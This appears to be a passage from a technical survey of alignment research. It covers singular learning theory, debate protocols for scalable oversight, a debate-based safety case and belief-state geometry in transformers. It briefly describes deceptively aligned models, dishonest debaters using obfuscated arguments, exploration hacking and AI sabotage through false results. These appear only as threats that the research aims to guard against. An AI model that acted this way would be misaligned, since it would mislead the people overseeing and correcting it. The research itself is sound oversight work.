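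The formula also gives the error on new data. Suppose the learner predicts the examples one at a time and updates after each. Its total loss over n examples equals the free energy F of the whole weight space, so its expected loss on the next example is how much F grows from n to n + 1. The first term grows by L and the second by λ log(n + 1) − λ log n ≈ λ/n, so the expected loss exceeds the best loss by about λ/n. If the image classifier above had a λ of 1,000, its excess loss would be about 0.02 instead of 10.

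The preferred solution can change with more data. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 20, and a complex one has λ = 60 but a loss 0.001 lower. With n samples, the complex solution has an advantage of 0.001n from its better fit and a penalty of 40 log n for its extra complexity. It is preferred once n/log n exceeds 40,000, at about 527,000 samples.

| Samples | Gain from lower loss | Cost of complexity | Preferred solution |
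|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 461 | simple, by 361 |
| 500,000 | 500 | 525 | simple, by 25 |
| 550,000 | 550 | 529 | complex, by 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 553 | complex, by 447 |

The odds are exponential in the difference, so the switch is abrupt. At 500,000 samples they favour the simple solution by about 65 billion to one, and at 550,000 they favour the complex one by nearly 2 billion to one. Researchers call this abrupt switch a phase transition. The calculation leaves out the smaller terms, including the effect of the learner's prior beliefs. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) points out that a different prior can delay a transition or remove it.

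### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space with billions of dimensions. Researchers instead start from the trained weights w*, take many small gradient steps with random noise added to each, and record how far the loss rises on average. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)),

where the average is over weights w drawn with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

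The sampling procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The setting β controls how strongly it favours low loss, and γ controls how strongly it pulls the weights back towards w*.

For one weight with loss μw²/2, the formula works out to

λ̂ = ½ · nβμ/(nβμ + γ).

This is close to the correct value of 1/2 when γ is small, but falls to 1/4 when γ equals nβμ. Too strong a pull therefore makes the estimate undercount directions that matter. If the pull is too weak, the sampler can move away to different solutions. The estimate can also be negative if training stopped before reaching a minimum, because the sampler may then find weights with lower loss nearby.

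### Susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions

The LLC is one number for a whole network or, in refined versions, for one of its parts. It does not show which training examples are responsible. Susceptibilities are meant to show this.

Let φ be any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the rise in loss when only one part of the network varies, and let ⟨φ⟩ be its average over the sampler's draws. Now replace a small fraction h of the training data with examples of some other kind. The susceptibility measures how ⟨φ⟩ responds:

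χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where ΔL is the loss on the new examples minus the loss on the original data. The right-hand side needs only draws around the existing network, so researchers can estimate the effect of a change in data without retraining. The reason is that extra examples of one kind make the posterior favour weights that handle them well. If those weights also tend to have a high φ, the average of φ goes up. *Structural Inference* (2025), which applied susceptibilities to small language models, treats them as a kind of rate of change of the LLC.

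Bayesian influence functions use almost the same calculation. An ordinary influence function estimates how one training example affects a model's output, but it requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is impossible for degenerate networks. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse with a covariance over sampled weights. Slightly increasing the weight on training example j, whose loss is ℓⱼ, changes ⟨φ⟩ at a rate of −β Cov(φ, ℓⱼ). They report that the method scales efficiently to networks with billions of parameters.

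### From data to behaviour

Timaeus describes a chain from training data to behaviour. The data and the architecture determine the shape of the loss. That shape and the optimiser determine the learning process, which determines the algorithms the network learns and therefore how it generalises.

Behavioural tests cover only the last link, so they can miss a deceptively aligned model. Hoogland wants interpretability research to distinguish such a model from an aligned one, and alignment research to find data that produces the aligned one. In his view, developers already align models mainly through their choice of data, because today's alignment techniques are ordinary training methods applied to different data. For example, reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason if the reward comes from checking answers to maths problems, or to please people if the reward comes from their preferences.

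Timaeus began with developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms in a model during training, much as biologists study embryos. If a structure forms in a particular period, developers could change the data then, when a small change might have a large effect. This is still a plan, since Wang and Murfet have so far altered the data only at the start of training.

### Early experiments on stages of learning

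Timaeus's first experiments tested whether the LLC changes when a network learns something new. Its staff, working with researchers at the University of Melbourne and elsewhere, tracked the LLC of small transformers, the type of network behind language models, throughout training. One was a language model with 3 million weights. Changes in the LLC divided training into distinct stages, including some whose boundaries did not show up in the loss. The stages matched the learning of different patterns in the text, from common word pairs to phrases that recur within a passage. Refined LLCs also showed that individual attention heads, which move information between words, took on different roles.

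These were mostly descriptions after the fact. The theory had suggested that there would be stages, but not which ones or when. In mid-2023 Daniel Murfet used the free energy formula to make one sharper prediction, that there would be stages in which the loss stayed roughly constant while the LLC fell. The experiments then found one such stage in the language models and two in transformers trained on linear regression.

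Later work applied the theory to networks trained to infer a linear regression problem from examples in their prompt. The networks memorised the training problems when there were few of them and learned a general method when there were many. With an intermediate number, they learned the general method first and then switched to memorising. Memorising fits the training data better but has a higher LLC, which rises with the number of problems. The free energy formula therefore accounts for both the early preference for the general method and the later switch, although this explanation came after researchers had observed them.

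### A prediction for reinforcement learning

Elliott and colleagues worked in the opposite order, first proving a version of the free energy formula for reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss. Regret is the gap between an agent's average reward and the best it could earn. The main theorem's conditions hold, for example, if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. They used the formula to predict that training would pass through plateaus separated by sudden drops in regret, and that the LLC would rise at each drop. Other researchers had already seen the plateaus in reinforcement learning, so the rise in the LLC was the more informative prediction.

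They tested it on an agent that has to find a piece of cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. During training, the cheese was in the top-left corner much more often than anywhere else. The agent first moved up or left at random. It then headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. Over 25 runs, the average LLC rose from 28 to 126 to 329 across these three phases, as the theory predicted.

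The researchers chose training settings that made two transitions as common as possible, so the experiment does not show how often training follows this pattern. With other settings, the agent sometimes skipped the second phase. The LLC also drifted down late in the third phase, as training produced simpler representations of the same behaviour.

The second phase illustrates why this matters for alignment. An agent whose training stopped there would reach the cheese in many episodes, but it would be heading for the corner. According to the formula, a Bayesian learner can prefer such a policy to the intended one whenever its λ is lower by more than n/log n times its extra regret.

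### Steering training with data

Researchers can also use susceptibilities in reverse, to work out which change to the data should produce a desired change in the network. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. They put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each quantity they want to influence and a column for each training example. The smallest change to the data that should produce a desired change dμ in those quantities is χ⁺dμ, up to a constant, where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ.

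Their first test concerned the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. In the language model with 3 million weights, the susceptibilities linked this circuit to repeated phrases. Wang and Murfet retrained the model with the relevant words counting zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, four times at each setting. At zero, the circuit almost entirely failed to form. When the words counted more than usual, it formed sooner, and at four times the usual amount the models often had three induction heads instead of one or two. This was a genuine prediction, although it would have been surprising if a model had learned to continue repeated phrases without any reward for doing so.

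In the second, harder test, small transformers had to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as ")(". A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the opening and closing brackets. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because only a network that counts accepts them.

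Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and found that certain nearly nested strings raised the LLC of the nesting rule. They predicted that adding more of these strings would push training towards counting. 100 new networks trained on the original data averaged 31% accuracy on the omitted strings. With the added strings, all 100 learned to count, and average accuracy fell to 0.4%. Both rules give the same answer on every added string, so the labels on those strings gave no evidence for one rule over the other.

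A different set of strings, meant to make the counting rule more complex, raised average accuracy to about 50%. This was the intended direction, but it did not happen for the intended reason. The counting rule's LLC fell instead of rising, and the nesting rule's LLC fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the linear approximation behind their method.

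Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, then tried the method on a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score answers when developers train a language model on human preferences, and they tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias by comparing "easy" pairs, where the better answer is more elaborate, with "hard" pairs, where it is plainer. The researchers aimed for worse performance on easy pairs and better on hard ones, computed a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs, and retrained the model.

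Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard pairs but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy pairs, so overall accuracy barely changed. The gain on hard pairs was 36 percentage points for chat and almost zero for code. The model scored 1.4 points lower on a separate benchmark.

These figures are weaker evidence of foresight than the bracket result. The researchers chose the intervention's target and strength by trying several options on RM-Bench, which they also used to measure success, and they consulted the second benchmark too. The intervention was far too strong for the linear approximation to hold, so the theory supplied only its direction. The researchers acknowledge that the intervention's success at this strength is an empirical finding.

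They made a clearer prediction about a side effect. Accuracy fell by 44 points on easy pairs in which the model should prefer a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. They suspected that the cause was the unusually low weights patterning had given to 2,112 training pairs that ranked a long answer above a short refusal. When they reset these weights to normal and retrained, the drop shrank to 13 points, and the gain on hard pairs remained.

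Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours, but the same weights also worked on smaller and larger models in the same family, with gains of 16.0 and 13.6 points on hard pairs. On a model from another family, the gain was only 2.8 points. Patterning is not yet the best way to remove this bias. One competing method gained 13.2 points on a different model without retraining, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 million preference pairs scores 93.5% on hard pairs. The case for patterning is that it might also work for less obvious faults, if researchers can find a benchmark that measures them.

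### Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian learner, which considers every possible setting of the weights. Gradient descent follows a single path and may never come near the solution with the lowest free energy. The number of examples in the dataset, n, also has no exact equivalent in gradient descent, which takes a series of steps and may use the same example many times. The earlier figure of 527,000 samples is therefore not a forecast of when a real network would switch.

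SLT researchers accept that there is a gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. Hoogland calls Bayesian learning an idealised model whose predictions have to be tested on real networks. Wang and Murfet call the link to gradient descent a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support, and Elliott and colleagues describe the exact relationship as an open problem. The bracket experiment is probably the best evidence for a link. Some networks learned the nesting rule on the original data, but none did on data changed with the aim of making a Bayesian learner avoid it.

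Part of the theory does not depend on the link. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a separate Bayesian model. The LLC then describes the loss around the weights that training reached, however it reached them. This is enough to justify measuring a trained network, but not to predict which solution training will reach.

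Vanessa Kosoy, who works on agent foundations, considers developmental interpretability one of the most interesting research agendas in alignment. She likes that it tackles deep learning directly, uses a powerful mathematical tool that seems suitable, and balances theory with experiment. She is not convinced that the agenda should centre on phase transitions, and would put more emphasis on explaining generalisation, whether or not phase transitions are involved.

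Kosoy also thinks the theory lacks two important pieces. One is the link to gradient descent. Exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so she suggests extending SLT to an algorithm that a computer could run, perhaps a sampler that approaches the Bayesian answer over time. Some geometric quantity might then determine how long the algorithm takes, as λ determines how much data is needed. The other is an account of what makes neural networks special, since the theory applies to singular models in general and does not explain why transformers work so well. She thinks SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning if researchers found both.

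### Whether the estimates hold up at scale

Timaeus has checked its LLC estimator against exact values where these are known, but none are known for models with billions of weights. In early 2025, Timaeus reported that a few hundred draws from the sampler often gave consistent measurements even in large models, and it regarded its main concerns about scaling as resolved. But consistent measurements don't show that the sampler is measuring the LLC correctly.

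*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports evidence of this in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained solution. When the researchers pulled it back hard enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the pull and contained no information about the loss.

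They therefore restricted the draws to a region where the predictions barely changed. Within that region, ordinary curvature typically accounted for all but about 0.03% of the estimate, so Fisher information, a much older tool, would have given nearly the same answer. The estimate also kept growing as they weighted the sampler more strongly towards low loss, whereas in theory it should settle at λ.

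The measurements did contain some information about how the model works. Ji and colleagues ranked 144 parts of the network by estimated LLC and by how much the model's predictions changed when they disabled each part. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 on an artificial bracket-matching task, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. They studied a single model, and they had identified the relevant circuit only for the artificial task.

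Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between their samples and the intended distribution "is not under good theoretical control". Their results on the 9-billion-weight model show that the sampled covariances can still be useful for choosing data. If the sampler strays as far in other large models as it did in Pythia-1B, researchers could still use its output as an empirical guide, but could no longer rely on the free energy formula to explain why that output is useful or predict when it will stop being useful.

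## Debate: protocols in which honesty is meant to be the winning strategy

Debate is a method of oversight, unlike ARC's work and singular learning theory. It is meant to give a reliable training signal when the judge is weaker than the model. Since 2018, theorists have known rules under which the honest side wins if the debaters have unlimited computing power. For debaters with realistic computing power, the most efficient protocols handle only arguments whose conclusions still hold if a few steps are wrong, and a proof from October 2026 suggests that this limit will be hard to remove.

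### The original game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described debate as a training game for two copies of a model, which theorists call Alice and Bob:

1. Both debaters see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true things.
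4. The winner gains what the loser loses.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. A debater who drops a line of argument loses, so if Alice abandons Alaska and suggests Hawaii, Bob wins.

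The debate therefore follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare it to the game of Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's opening move was good, but can count the score at the end, which is evidence about the moves that led to it.

Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and a model might learn this by debating itself, as Go programs learn good moves by playing themselves. Neither debater has to lie, because both may give the same answer. After training, developers can use the model's answers without running the debate.

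Irving and colleagues thought the claim needed testing. In their first experiment, an honest program and a lying one argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. They took turns revealing single pixels to a classifier that could not see the rest. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9% if the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and to 74.4% if the liar could change its answer.

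### Why a weak judge can decide hard questions

The theory replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can decide the problems in the class P. If a model proposes solutions for it to check, the judge can decide problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Debate adds a second model that points out flaws, and the two models then take turns responding to each other. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially many steps.

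Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must also state how many are below 50 and how many are above. The true counts are 15 and 10, so if hers add up to 26, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice must split it the same way. After about seven rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A debate about how many numbers of up to 100 binary digits are prime takes only about 100 rounds, although there are about 10³⁰ such numbers.

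The same trick works for any computation that fits in a limited memory. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through, Bob picks the half that contains an error, and they repeat this until one step is left for the judge to check. If Alice's original answer is wrong, at least one half is wrong at every stage. If it is right, she can report the true contents each time and Bob has nothing to find. In the notation of complexity theory, any yes-or-no question q in PSPACE has the answer yes exactly when

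∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where H is a polynomial-time judge. In words, Alice has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next move, and so on until the judge accepts.

The judge does not need to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a circuit of s logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, its output and its two inputs, which takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. For any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

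Both results assume that Bob always knows where the error is. Irving and colleagues called their theorem an analogy and did not expect practical models to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters could exploit evasive answers and ambiguous wording, so the researchers added rules against this. One rule, cross-examination, would let a debater question a copy of its opponent saved at the moment it made a statement. The copy does not know how the debate went afterwards, so it cannot reinterpret the statement to fit what came later.

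They found no rule against what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it were not, it would have a factor between 2 and 89, so she makes four subclaims: it has no factor from 2 to 23, from 24 to 45, from 46 to 67, or from 68 to 89. Bob can quickly show that she is wrong, because dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1 for any prime p above 2, and this fails for 8,051. But the test does not reveal the factors, so he doesn't know which subclaim to attack. If he guesses, he has a one in four chance of picking the false subclaim, and then Alice splits that range as well.

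With a number this small, Bob can try every division and find that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Nobody has publicly factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Alice doesn't need to know the factors either.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried about a general method for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't. The debater then splits each of them in the same way until there are 1,024 small claims. Only one is false, so a random check has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, dishonest debaters could build arguments like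 this for every physics question they studied.

Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Whether such an argument is correct or flawed, the judge sees one debater defending it and the other insisting that it contains an error neither can find. A dishonest debater can then win with an obfuscated argument if the judge sides with the defender, or by claiming that a correct argument contains an error if the judge sides with the critic.

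Irving and others had already pointed out that the best play might be too hard to compute. But their theorems gave Bob unlimited computing power, so they could not show how often this would matter. Human debaters have limited power, and they often know an answer through experience and intuition, which need not match any step-by-step argument a layperson could follow. Knowing that an opponent is wrong may therefore not help them find the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could have verified in full with their own resources. The problems that debate can settle then shrink from PSPACE to a much more modest class called MA, in which a polynomial-time checker with access to random numbers reads a written proof.

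### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided obfuscation by having Alice write out the whole argument. In the simplest version of their protocol:

1. Alice writes down every step.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

The protocol treats human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they learned in training, so only the judge's queries take human time. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater needs computing time proportional to about T log T, and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements however large T is. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because Bob, the debater who checks the argument, can go through it step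 by step. Developers could use the protocol to train a model to draft long contracts while people read only a few sentences of each draft.

A second version allows for disagreement between human judges. Suppose Alice, reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, excludes one because she expects 75% of people to see a clear flaw in its method. If Bob challenges this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. The theorem assumes that if each of these probabilities is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer is off by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements then grows with K² but not with T.

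The constant number of judgements can still be large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of a disputed step, although the computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. A more basic limitation is that the protocol requires a complete argument that people could check in full and that Alice can write out. Barnes and Christiano had expected limited debaters to succeed in such cases. To go further, a protocol would have to let debaters examine part of an argument too large to write down.

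### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, therefore went back to splitting claims, but no longer asked Bob to find the mistake. He only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. Their original theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, an assumption explained below. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, corrected it in July 2026. The revised protocol runs as follows:

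1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward that depends on how far Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. These probabilities imply a new estimate for the current claim. If it differs from his earlier one, Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
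4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it, with higher stakes.
5. After d rounds, a person judges the last claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from the verdict.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that the main claim is certainly false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is 90% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. If she picks a subclaim and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero.

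The theorem has two halves. An honest Alice who can answer all of her subclaims, and whose argument is stable, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. Here ρ measures how sensitive her argument is to errors. The second half covers every possible strategy for Alice, including obfuscation. For each there is a Bob, with not too much more computing power than Alice, who holds her average payoff to

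P/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where P is the fraction of questions she answers correctly and η is a small allowance for error. A lying Alice therefore earns less than an honest one.

The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find him some other way. The bound on his size contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so q has to stay small. The guarantee also holds only on average over a distribution of questions.

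It also relies on a weak form of equilibrium, the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other adapts to it. Bob's winning strategy depends on what Alice does, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for each update to Alice.

### What stability means

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, even if the errors coincide in the worst possible way.

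Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most about a 4% chance of being wrong. But if only 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, a single mistake overturns it and ρ is 50. In a proof with 99 steps that must all be right, ρ is 99.

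The difference multiplies every time the debaters split a claim. It takes roughly ρ^d debates before training starts to receive a useful signal, and with three levels of splitting the numbers are as follows:

| How the 99 subclaims support the conclusion | Errors that can overturn it | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority is needed and 66 hold | 17 | about 4 | about 64 |
| A majority is needed and 50 hold | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
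| All 99 are needed | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

For the last kind of argument, debate is no faster than checking every branch of the tree.

The requirement comes from the same symmetry that Barnes and Christiano found. Against a correct 99-step proof, a dishonest Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is almost 99% likely to be right. An honest Bob would give the same kind of answer to an obfuscated argument. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, since instability can prevent Alice from winning with a correct answer but does not help her win with a false one. They also think it reasonable to distrust a conclusion that is sensitive to many imprecise human judgements.

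### The October 2026 protocol

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, simplified the rules and strengthened the guarantee for the same class of stable problems. At each level:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must imply what she said about the current claim, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates ρ for her argument. If it is above an agreed limit, she loses.
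3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and they continue with that one.

At the bottom, a person checks the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

To calculate ρ, Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of at least zero, so that every set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, which is ρ, and then picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. With 66 supporting studies out of 99, each supporting study gets a weight of 1/17 and the rest get zero, so he picks one of the 66 at random.

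The proof starts from the case where Alice's claim is false although her answers imply it. Correcting her false answers would then overturn the claim, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d, and repeating the debate makes catching her as close to certain as the judge wants. Bob only needs to understand how the claims in the argument depend on each other. He doesn't have to know which subclaims are false or estimate how likely they are.

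Honesty is now a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable than a Stackelberg equilibrium would. The guarantee now covers the worst case as well as the average. An honest Alice still needs a stable argument and correct answers to her subclaims.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better under the same assumptions. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the claims at the bottom are all different, any reliable check needs on the order of ρ^d human judgements, including those that Bob simulates. This holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree. To beat this bound, a protocol would have to use more than black-box answers from human judges. Classical proof systems do this by examining the code of the computation they are checking,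 but Li and colleagues find it implausible that a protocol could do the same with human judgement.

Removing the second debater leads to a similar restriction. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which has an incentive to be truthful. They use a single model that has to convince the judge. Other researchers had proved that this cannot work for every computation that relies on a black box, so Chen and colleagues study two special cases. In the first, the result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the human answers change, and the judge needs to check only about 1/ε answers. Li and colleagues note that, for a single step, this is a special case of their own condition. In the second, the black box has a simple algebraic structure. A database might have such a structure, but it is hard to imagine human judgement having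 one.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who ran the 2020 experiments with Christiano, commented on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving in 2025. She was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the difficulty was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same, and that the new protocol did not solve the examples in her original post. The stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that fails if any step is wrong.

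Barnes saw two ways in which debate might still succeed. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because a compact, stable argument usually exists for anything the debaters know. She thought there were clear exceptions to the latter, such as a model that has learned to translate without ever seeing example translations, but they might be uncommon. Second, a protocol might make it possible to tell whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. For example, a mathematician can often tell quickly that a proposed lemma is false, even in a long proof.

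Irving agreed and said his team hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments. He thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, his co-author on other work, asked why the result should not count for more, since it showed that dishonest arguments can lose. Pfau thought the practical question was how many resources it would take to make models more reliable through debate.

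The main defence of the stability requirement is that Alice can often make her argument stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported that a stable version of an argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports its basic claims, much as a majority vote corrects individual mistakes. They left open how often such evidence exists and whether a judge could tell that it is independent. The 2026 revision suggests using a computer proof checker for mathematical subclaims, where every step matters, and debate for the rest.

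The October proof strengthens Barnes's case. It rules out an efficient check of sensitive arguments as long as human judgement is a black box, so a better scoring rule will not be enough. Her second route is close to one of that paper's open questions, whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. But this depends on the two having similar abilities. Irving noted in the same discussion that a much stronger Alice may be able to use arguments that Bob can't handle.

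### A safety case built on debate

A protocol is only one part of an argument that a model is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what the rest might look like for a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company. The danger they consider is sabotage, for instance through false results. The AI works in a sealed datacentre that the company resets after each task, and debate training continues while it is in use. Their case has four main claims:

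1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the model is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

None of the four can be established by proof alone. For the first, a proof can show that suitable debaters exist, but whether training finds them is mostly an empirical question. Training might fail to find them because of exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids high-reward strategies so that training does not reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to rule this out. The tools they suggest include ARC's heuristic explanations and the susceptibilities of singular learning theory.

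The second claim depends most on theory. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that explores every branch of the argument and asks a judge about each one, which would take far too long to run. A theorem can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, but not that the answers are true, which also requires stable arguments and good human judgement. Judges' random mistakes should average out during training, but their shared biases will not. Researchers could look for biases by running trial debates on mathematics, where they know the right answers, but good judgement there might not carry over to questions without known answers. In the 2025 discussion, Irving gave a directly relevant example of bias, which is that people like to be optimistic that new safety schemes will work.

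The third claim is empirical, since developers would have to show that continued training keeps up with changes in the model's work. It also depends on human judgement, because that training uses the same kind of verdicts. The fourth is about the datacentre's security and how much damage a few bad actions could do. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, and that causing a disaster would take more errors than the model can make. The argument fails if a single action could cause a disaster, so it does not cover high-stakes uses. Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for stability blank, and wrote that nobody could yet turn their sketch into a strong argument for safety. The October 2026 protocol improves the theorem behind the second claim but does not fill that gap.

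## Simplex: networks as trackers of beliefs about hidden states

The theorems about debate treat a model as a player in a game and don't describe what happens inside it. Simplex, like ARC, studies a model's internals, but it starts from the training data instead of the weights. Its founders argue that the data determine which probabilities a good predictor must track, and therefore what structure training should build. Predicting that structure and then looking for it has worked well in small networks trained on artificial data. Language models show some signs of such structure, but nobody can yet calculate what shape it should have for ordinary text, and finding it would not reveal how a model will use it.

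### Belief states

The theory comes from computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. It describes a source of data as a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the simple example of a machine that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. The machine has three states: S₀ when the next output is the 0, S₁ when it is the 1, and S_R when it is the random bit.

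An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment can't be sure which state the machine is in. The best they can do is keep a probability for each state, written as a row η = (P(S₀), P(S₁), P(S_R)). This is the belief state. For each symbol x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. By Bayes' rule, the belief after seeing x is

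η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing x.

Suppose the observer starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and sees a 1. S₁ always emits a 1 and moves to S_R, which contributes 1/3 to S_R. S_R emits a 1 half the time and moves to S₀, which contributes 1/6 to S₀. S₀ never emits a 1, so it contributes nothing. So ηT⁽¹⁾ is (1/6, 0, 1/3), and dividing by the sum of 1/2 gives a new belief of (1/3, 0, 2/3).

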